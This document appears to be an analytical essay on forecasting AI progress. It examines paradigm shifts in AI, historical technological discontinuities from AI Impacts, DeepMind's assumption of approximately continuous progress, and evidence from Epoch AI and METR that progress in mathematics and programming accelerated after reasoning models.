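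In one experiment, researchers took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had less than a twofold effect. The gains also overlapped. Making all the changes together, including replacing a recurrent network with a transformer, produced a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes. For each type they fitted the scaling power law, L = a·C^(−b), after subtracting from the prediction error L the 1.9 that they estimated no model can remove. The exponent b was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improved faster as computation increased. Setting the two errors equal shows how the transformer's advantage grows:

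f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues found an advantage of about 8 in the lower part of their experimental range and 29 higher in that range. Extending the curves gave about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and 352 at the scale of 2023 models.

All the improvements together produced an estimated 3,360-fold gain, or 11.7 doublings. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 8.5 of these doublings, or 72%. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for another 16%.

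These figures depend on extending the curves to models that used many thousands of times more computation than the experiments. Changing the difference between the two values of b by a quarter can lower the overall estimate from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with the years of careful tuning that transformers have received. The conclusion that a few changes mattered most is more secure, because the transformer and the better balance together account for most of the progress in all these tests.

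If the estimates are roughly right, someone comparing small models in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its eventual importance. The difference in slope was a better sign, but a researcher can find it only by training both designs at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some valuable methods might even perform worse than existing ones at small scale.

Their results also make steady progress harder to interpret. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that an apparent stream of new inventions may be one invention whose lead over an old baseline keeps growing. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the efficiency of a series of transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

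### Pretrained models and reasoning models

Language researchers usually built a separate system for each task, such as translating or summarising, and tested it on a dataset made for that task. A pretrained language model learns by predicting words in a huge collection of text and can then do many tasks with little or no further training. Pretraining therefore turned many separate problems into the single problem of building a good general model. Scores on single datasets became less informative, and developers began asking users to choose the better of two models' answers.

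Many specialists found that their subject had largely disappeared. The linguist R. Thomas McCoy recalled that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 26 language researchers. Some of the changes these researchers reported fitted familiar cycles, but others, including changes in benchmarking and software, seemed to have no precedent.

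Pretraining was a paradigm shift for language researchers, but it was closer to normal science for engineers who were already building large neural networks. They kept using transformers and adding data and computation, which Koch and Peterson treat as a continuation of the scaling that followed AlexNet.

Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. Developers added this training to pretrained transformers, so most of the skills researchers already had remained useful. The main problems, such as mathematics and programming, were also familiar. The standard of success changed somewhat, because a score is now hard to interpret without knowing how much computation the model used to answer.

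Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although each answer also costs much more. This estimate does not show whether reasoning models changed the rate of progress. They look like the weakest of the five candidates, but there is also the least evidence about them, because Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021 and Gundlach and colleagues' ends in 2023.

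| Candidate | Problems | Methods | Standard of success | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to learning, late 1980s | Changed | Changed | Changed | Lost much of their value |
| Deep learning, 2012 | Mostly the same | Changed | Partly changed | Lost some value |
| Transformers, 2017 | The same | Changed within deep learning | The same | Mostly kept their value |
| Pretrained models, about 2018 to 2022 | Changed for language researchers | Mostly scaled up | Changed | Lost much of their value for specialists in single language tasks |
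| Reasoning models, 2024 | Mostly the same | New training stage | Partly changed | Mostly kept their value |

### Dhar's paradigms and Alexander's tree

Dhar divides the history of AI since the mid-1960s into four paradigms, separated by three shifts. He uses "paradigm" loosely, to mean the theories and methods that a community accepts. In his account, each new paradigm overcame a bottleneck in the one before. Machine learning removed the need to write rules by hand, deep learning removed much of the need to choose features, and pretrained models removed the need to build a separate model for each task. Dhar calls the fourth paradigm "general intelligence", and he counts transformers as part of the technology behind it, not as a separate shift.

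Bottlenecks are useful to a forecaster because researchers often complain about them before anyone finds a way round them. But they are little help in predicting when someone will. Choosing features by hand was a nuisance for about two decades before deep learning made it much less necessary.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, instead lists six discoveries that led to modern language models:

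- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- transformers and large language models in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason step by step in 2024

He compares these to branching points on an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, but their last common ancestor with some other kinds of neural network is much older. We can then ask someone who says that AGI needs a new paradigm where that paradigm would branch off. One that branched off just before transformers would still use deep learning, so it would require much less invention than one that branched off before neural networks.

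The two histories overlap little. Both include deep learning, but Dhar has no separate entry for transformers, and Alexander has none for expert systems or the statistical methods that replaced them. His tree does not show those methods as ancestors of language models. Alexander's list therefore omits the change from expert systems to statistical methods, which is the change that best passes Kuhn's tests.

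Tracing a successful technology backwards can understate or omit the research that leads to the next paradigm. In 1985, a tree of the research behind the leading AI systems would have run through logic and expert systems, with neural networks on a minor branch. The next paradigm could also come from a branch that nobody includes today because it hasn't led to anything important yet.

### The counting problem

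The number of paradigm shifts in AI since 1985 depends on how finely one divides the history. Dhar's scheme has three and the list of candidates has five, but only the move from rules to learning clearly passes all four tests. Someone who defines the paradigm as training layered networks by gradual adjustment could say there have been none since LeNet. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, revisited LeNet in 2022 and concluded that not much had changed at that level in 33 years.

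Counting one paradigm shift between 1985 and 2025 gives an average of one every 40 years, counting three gives one about every 13 years, and counting five gives one every 8 years. Two forecasters who use such rates to estimate the time until the next shift could therefore differ by a factor of five because they count different changes as shifts, even if they agree on every event in the history of AI.

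The time between paradigms also depends on whether we date each one from its invention or from when it took over. Hidden Markov models existed for about twenty years before they won DARPA's contests. The transformer came 28 years after deep learning began if we count from LeNet in 1989, but only five years after if we count from AlexNet. Forecasters should use invention dates to predict when researchers will invent the next paradigm, and the later dates to predict when it will take over.

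The size of an efficiency gain can depend on when someone measures it, so a forecaster who counts only changes with large enough gains may still face these choices. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the transformer would have fallen short of a hundredfold threshold at the scale of 2017 models but met it at the scale of 2023 models.

It seems better to count only past changes of the kind that AGI is supposed to need. A forecaster who expects AGI to need a change as deep as the move from rules to learning then has only one precedent, which is almost useless for estimating a rate. Including smaller changes provides more data, but the resulting rate may be for changes too small to matter.

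## Sudden jumps above a past trend

A forecaster can ask how often performance has jumped far above its past trend, without considering how researchers work. This avoids disputes over what counts as a paradigm but raises new ones about which trends to examine and which curves to fit. The fullest such study is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, continued until 2020. The group searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI.

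### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came, compared with an extrapolation of the past trend. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / past yearly gain − years since the old record

Suppose someone set the old record of 600 units five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For exponential trends, the researchers do the same calculation with logarithms.

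They call a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer jump large. They also judge whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. When the earlier data are sparse or scattered, a new record can be far above the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes large ones much easier to find in slow trends. Doubling a record overnight is a 70-year jump if the record normally grows by 1% a year, but only a two-year jump if it normally doubles every two years. Most measures of AI grow fast. METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 200,000. The next model after o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, would have to complete tasks that take a person about 190 working years. An advance in AI could therefore be very surprising without coming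 near the ten-year threshold.

### How often technologies have jumped

The group collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched online for graphs with sudden rises. They ended up with 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the price of books. In these they found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 events. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, and 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump.

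These rates are upper bounds, because the researchers picked trends that looked discontinuous. The bounds are loose, since the researchers examined only part of the history of some trends. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once per thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump among fifty unrelated trends in a decade is about 40%. A jump on at least one AI benchmark is therefore much more likely than a jump in general ability.

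| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Possible sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 | None known |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphs on land |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 | None clear |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable, which worked for a month |
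| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | None known |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Growing range of aeroplanes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Discovery of fission in 1938 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Growing speed and range of rockets |
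| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A related material in 1986 |

Before most of these jumps, there was a sign outside the trend data, often a technology that was improving elsewhere but could not yet compete. Such signs are easier to notice in hindsight, and nobody has counted how often similar signs were not followed by a jump.

Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had no large jumps. One likely reason is that a builder can push a single feature very far by sacrificing the others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. In *Discontinuous progress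 in history* (2020), Katja Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years.

### Nuclear weapons

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. Between early gunpowder and 1942, the energy they released per kilogram rose from about half to nearly twice that of TNT, or about two doublings in eleven centuries. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight, which added eleven doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress, or over 3,000 under other reasonable fits to the past trend.

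The first nuclear bombs were such a large jump in explosive power because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no alternative in between. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that a more popular explanation, critical mass, accounts for very little of the jump. Critical mass is the amount of uranium or plutonium below which a chain reaction dies out, so even the first bomb had to be powerful. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

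Physicists had reason to expect the jump to nuclear weapons, though nothing in the history of explosives pointed to it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reports that most physicists came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, and suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. Spending a small amount every year made little sense for a weapon that would need an enormous sum to work at all. A surge of spending on an unproven technology might be a sign that insiders expect a jump, although the spending on nuclear weapons was secret.

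The jump from nuclear weapons does not appear in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, even excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it provides no evidence that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosions cheaper.

### Why the missile was predictable

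By 1945 the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was an aeroplane that averaged 288 knots. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, which travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that this jump equalled about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

Grace argues that someone watching rockets could plausibly have predicted it. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the best angle, with range R has

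horizontal speed = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres. This requires about 3,570 metres per second, or nearly 7,000 knots, which is 24 times the speed of the aeroplane. A much slower missile would land in the sea and set no record. To be less than a century ahead of the trend, the missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have flown less than 300 kilometres.

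The jump therefore depended on rockets improving faster than aeroplanes, and on their speed not counting until they could cover a minimum distance. Both conditions were visible by 1944, when Germany's V-2 rocket could hit a target about 320 kilometres away. By the same formula, its horizontal speed was about 2,400 knots, far above any aeroplane's. A forecaster could have predicted the jump and its rough size thirteen years ahead, though its date would have been harder to predict, as with the turbojet.

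The first non-stop transatlantic flight produced a jump in crossing speed for the same reason. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners did not average until around 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity. But aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919. By then, sixteen years of gradual improvement had made them about four times as fast as the best liner, and the first crossing added all of that improvement to the record at once.

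### Paradigm shifts without a jump

Constant's main example of a technological revolution, the turbojet, did not cause a jump in airspeed when it arrived. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956, when jets had already been flying for 17 years. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths either, because deaths were already falling and an earlier drug had worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

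Deep learning provides a test within AI. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best entry in the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The past yearly gain was thus 2.4 percentage points and AlexNet's was 9.4, so the formula gives a jump of 9.4/2.4 − 1, or about three years. A straight line is a poor model here, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also uses the logarithm of the error rate, which makes the jump four years, and its reciprocal, which makes it six.

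None of these estimates reaches ten years, but the test is weak because two earlier contests provide only one year-on-year change. If the 2011 winner had scored 27%, even the straight-line estimate would have been nearly eight years. A jump of three to six years would also matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI within ten years.

The chess record is longer and steadier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard computers. It finds no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was four years, and it came when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, at about the same time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during this steady climb. Deep Blue used special hardware and was not on the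 list, but ordinary programs also passed the best human players without any large jump.

Paradigm shifts and discontinuities can therefore each occur without the other. The Paris Gun, for example, was a discontinuity but not a paradigm shift, because it was still a gun. Someone who expects a new AI paradigm to bring a jump needs a reason beyond the paradigm shift itself.

### Choosing a curve that removes the jump

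Every estimate of a jump depends on a curve fitted to the earlier data. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the researchers followed the Royal Navy's largest class of warships from 1637 to 1876. They treated growth as linear at first and exponential later, and found eleven jumps of more than ten years in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity. They then tried a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date:

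tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants fitted to the data. With this curve, all eleven jumps of more than ten years disappear. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship that the researchers compared with the same trend, is 11 years early instead of 416.

But the curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so by its measure no ship launched in 1858, however large, could be more than 11 years early. Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The hyperbola described the past well but would have been a terrible forecast. Similarly, when a new AI model scores far above an exponential trend, an analyst can draw a steeper curve through all the points and call the model ordinary. It is fairer to choose the curve before the new result arrives and to check whether later results also fit it.

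Different measures of the same event can also give different results. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere compared the *Great Eastern* with earlier ships by length and put it only about 40 years ahead.

### The argument for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning partly on the assumption that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computation, data and research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity". If it holds, developers could test safety measures on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. The plan can accommodate occasional surprises on narrow tasks, but not large or frequent jumps in general capabilities.

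The assumption relates capabilities to inputs such as research effort, not to time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months and capabilities could rise sharply, and Shah and colleagues would still count this as continuous. Someone who accepts their whole argument could therefore still expect a sudden jump when capabilities are plotted against time. The assumption is also hard to refute, because research effort has no agreed measure. If a model were surprisingly capable, a defender could always say that effective effort had grown more than anyone realised.

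The first premise is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are trying hard to improve the same thing. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If success depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternatives to one another, overall progress is a sum of many contributions, and a sum fluctuates less than its parts. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves fewer big ones.

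Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts as evidence. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate "extremely low", but AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years at the time. By 2020 it had counted 88, 20 of them robust, and Grace had come to think jumps were more common, though still not very common. Grace also left open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them. The lack of large jumps in measures of product performance fits the premise, but that evidence covers only six trends. Shah and colleagues concede that the base rate may not apply to a large enough paradigm shift, which could bring a new set of problems and a different rate of progress.

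The second premise is that AI's general capabilities have so far not jumped. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. But they also cite Owen (2024), who predicted scores on broad benchmarks for models with ten times more computation and was wrong by up to 20 percentage points, which leaves room for a substantial jump.

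Scores on single tasks are more erratic. Some stay near the level of guessing as models grow and then rise sharply, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step, and the two they describe involved about ten times as much computation or more. Part of the effect comes from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right independently with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%, and it reaches 90% when p is 0.99. With partial credit, the score would rise steadily.

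The jump is still real. A computer program with one wrong line may be useless, so its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump. They also point out that many of these studies vary a model's size but not how people use it. A cheap new technique for getting more out of existing models could cause a larger jump, and if outsiders discovered it, it could spread before developers had tested its effects.

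The third premise is that nobody has found a convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception. Shah and colleagues rely partly on AI Impacts, which reviewed about a dozen proposed reasons. One is that humans achieve far more than other apes despite the small evolutionary distance, so a small increase in intelligence may greatly increase what can be achieved. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, such as science, and that much of human success may come from language and shared inventions. Another proposed reason is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would cause a sudden jump. But people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare.

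Shah and colleagues take the objection about threshold effects most seriously. For example, reasoning might become useful only once a model can keep a long argument coherent, and many abilities might then appear together. AI Impacts replies with an economic argument. If a gun is worth a hundred times more when its bullets travel at 500 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so the speed may jump while value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, though they are only one case. Shah and colleagues add that many technologies have thresholds but that jumps are rare.

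That last reply works for someone who knows nothing about the particular threshold. Four of the ten large robust events involved crossing the Atlantic, and a forecaster could have seen two of the faster technologies, the aeroplane and the missile, coming. Once such a technology is visible, the base rate for all technologies is the wrong one to use. AI Impacts suggests that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars arrive. AI agents that work several times faster than people, but are too unreliable to work alone, are in a similar position. But people can already use some of that speed by checking the agents' work, which should make any eventual jump smaller than the missile's.

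## Lasting changes in the rate of AI progress

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. It brings progress forward by more each year, whereas a jump brings it forward only once. AI probably had a trend break in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, and there is some evidence of another at one company since late 2025.

### Telling a break from a jump

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 8 points a year. In one case, a new model scores 8 points above the trend, and progress then continues at 8 points a year. In another, no single model stands out, but the rate rises to 15 points a year.

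| Time since the change | Old trend | After a jump | After a trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 years | 24 | 32 | 45 |

The jump puts progress permanently one year ahead of the old trend. The break makes less difference at first but overtakes the jump after about fourteen months. If AI becomes transformative 40 points above the starting level, the old trend reaches that level in five years, the jump in four, and the break in two years and eight months.

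Real models scatter by several points around any trend line, so a jump and a break are easy to confuse in the first year. A model well above the trend might reflect a jump, the start of a break, or chance. A jump and a break can also happen together.

### Testing curves on later data

A line that may bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst can choose where it bends and by how much. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of a break. A better test is to fit both lines to the data up to some date, use them to predict the results of later models, and compare the errors.

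In May 2024, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 132.3. If the best score had then risen by 8 points a year, it would have been about 137 in mid-December, and at 15 points a year it would have been about 141. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 that month. The faster rate gave a much better forecast, but in May nobody had a reason to expect it. A curve with a bend can forecast better than a straight line only once the data used to fit it include some models from after the bend.

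In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI ran the contest on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning programs. The eight candidates were:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
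- a line that bends where the data favour a bend
- five smooth curves that speed up, ranging from one barely steeper than a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date

For ECI, the first round used models up to June 2024. The researchers fitted all eight curves, measured how badly each predicted the models of the next six months, added one more data point, and repeated the process. Their measure of error was the root mean square:

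error = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

They had chosen six months as the main test in advance, and they also calculated errors for the next model alone and for periods of up to a year. A company that splits the same progress into more releases can seem to be moving faster, so they repeated the analysis with one score per day instead of one per model. The main conclusions stayed the same.

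The two separate lines gave the best predictions for ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

Epoch AI has strong evidence that progress sped up on three measures, but it cannot give a precise rate because several of the smooth curves did nearly as well as the two lines. The choice of curve matters a great deal for long forecasts. Two straight lines imply that progress will continue at the new pace, whereas a hyperbola implies that it will keep getting faster until the forecast breaks down.

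The contest also relied partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to give them their own curve.

### When the break happened

Epoch AI had already estimated when progress sped up. From 149 models dating from December 2021 to December 2025, it selected the 17 that set a new ECI record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When the researchers refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates put the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and the date between March 2023 and August 2024. They didn't compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, but the later study did.

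OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the fitted break and later than the 90% range of dates. If the dates are right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

However, the requirement that the two lines meet could have made the break seem too early. Suppose the rate changed on the day that o1-preview came out, and that there was also a jump of J points. Two lines that must meet can reproduce the jump only by crossing earlier:

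years too early = J / (new rate − old rate)

With rates of 15.5 and 8.3 points per year, a jump of only 3 points makes the two trend lines cross five months earlier, in April instead of September. The later study allowed for a jump and found one, so the April date is compatible with a break that began with reasoning models.

The date may also be early because some of the apparent acceleration was a recovery from an unusually slow year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was only 127.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, then raised the record by 5 points within seven weeks. For the time horizon, the same method puts the break in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview, with a speed-up of 40%.

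### What could have caused it

Reasoning models were a modest change by the tests of a paradigm shift, since they added a new training stage to the same kind of network. If they caused the break, then a modest change in method can alter the rate of progress. But several things changed at about the same time: developers used much more reinforcement learning, their models began writing out intermediate steps, and companies let the models use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI does not try to separate these effects, which would probably require training otherwise identical models with and without each change.

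How long the faster pace will last depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is reinforcement learning, the fast growth may partly reflect how little computation developers used to devote to it. A company that devotes 1% of its computation to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 revision, predicts for this reason that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

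Using more computation when running a model can raise its scores even if the underlying model is no better. Scores would jump when companies adopted this practice, but would grow faster after that only while companies kept increasing the amount of computation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly argues that much of the improvement in early 2026 probably came from code interpreters, automatic checking and other software around the model. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and this gives some support to both explanations. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a break in the trend.

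The acceleration may also be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on these, and all three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming. Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because WeirdML V2 is also scored automatically. Still, progress on messier work seems slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with records of research work inside AI companies. It estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons inferred from ECI would be 33 and 41 times as long. From June to October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. These records begin in 2026, so they can't show whether AI progress on everyday research work sped up in 2024.

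Another possible explanation, that the break is an artefact of measurement, doesn't fit the dates. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, so measured horizons should grow faster in that range. In the figures that Epoch AI used, they grew more slowly there. The best horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 22 minutes in September 2024, doubling every nine months. It then rose from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 289 minutes in November 2025, doubling every four months. Correcting for this flaw would therefore make the acceleration larger.

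A change in which company leads can also create a false appearance of acceleration. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth moved towards tenfold without either company's growth speeding up. A chart of record scores can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

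None of these artefacts seems large enough to explain a similar change on three measures. The most likely explanation is that progress in mathematics and programming really did accelerate, mainly because of reinforcement learning and extra computation at inference time. How far the acceleration extends to other work is much less certain.

### How long the break took to notice

Epoch AI's two fitted dates put the break between April and October 2024. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues said that growth in the time horizon might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that they thought the horizon might be doubling every three to five months instead of every seven, but this estimate rested on six data points. The first published suggestion of a change therefore came 5 to 11 months after the break, and few forecasters could have relied on it.

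Firmer evidence took until January 2026, 15 to 21 months after the change, when METR revised its estimates:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not present this as proof of a break. It attributed most of the difference between the columns to the choice of tasks, which lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models. But the acceleration also appears in the old tasks alone, where the doubling time since 2024 is little more than half the long-run figure, so the new tasks affect how large the acceleration is more than whether it appears. Epoch AI's comparison of curves followed in April 2026, at least a year and a half after the break.

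Some delay in detecting the change was unavoidable. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days doubles 1.9 times a year, and one that doubles every 89 days doubles 4.1 times. Six months after a change from the slower rate to the faster one, the best model is only about one doubling above the old trend. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281 minutes, which is also about one doubling either way. An analyst would therefore need several models, over perhaps a year, to tell the two rates apart, and would need longer to detect a smaller change.

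More frequent measurement would help only a little, because measurements of different models share many of the same errors. If a task suite has too few long tasks, every strong model's score is uncertain for the same reason. Analysts might get earlier warning by looking at what causes the rate of progress to change. OpenAI announced o1-preview months before anyone could have measured a change in the rate of progress, and a forecaster who understood how little developers had spent on reinforcement learning could have guessed that rapid gains would follow. This would have been only a guess, since many promising training methods don't produce such gains.

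### Cotra's forecast for 2026

The delay affected even well-informed forecasters. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains the reasoning. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

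The choice of trend mattered more than anything else in the forecast. Starting from 4.9 hours in late November 2025, METR's three doubling times on the new tasks lead to very different results at the end of 2026:

- 196 days: about 20 hours
- 131 days: about 41 hours
- 89 days: about 110 hours

Cotra's median was close to the slowest of these. The middle one was already above the 80th percentile.

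Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Within weeks, Cotra wrote that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time horizon figures as of October 2026. The highest is about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubled every 129 days from there, which is METR's corrected estimate for models since 2023, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of December. If that trend has held, the true horizon is well above Cotra's original range.

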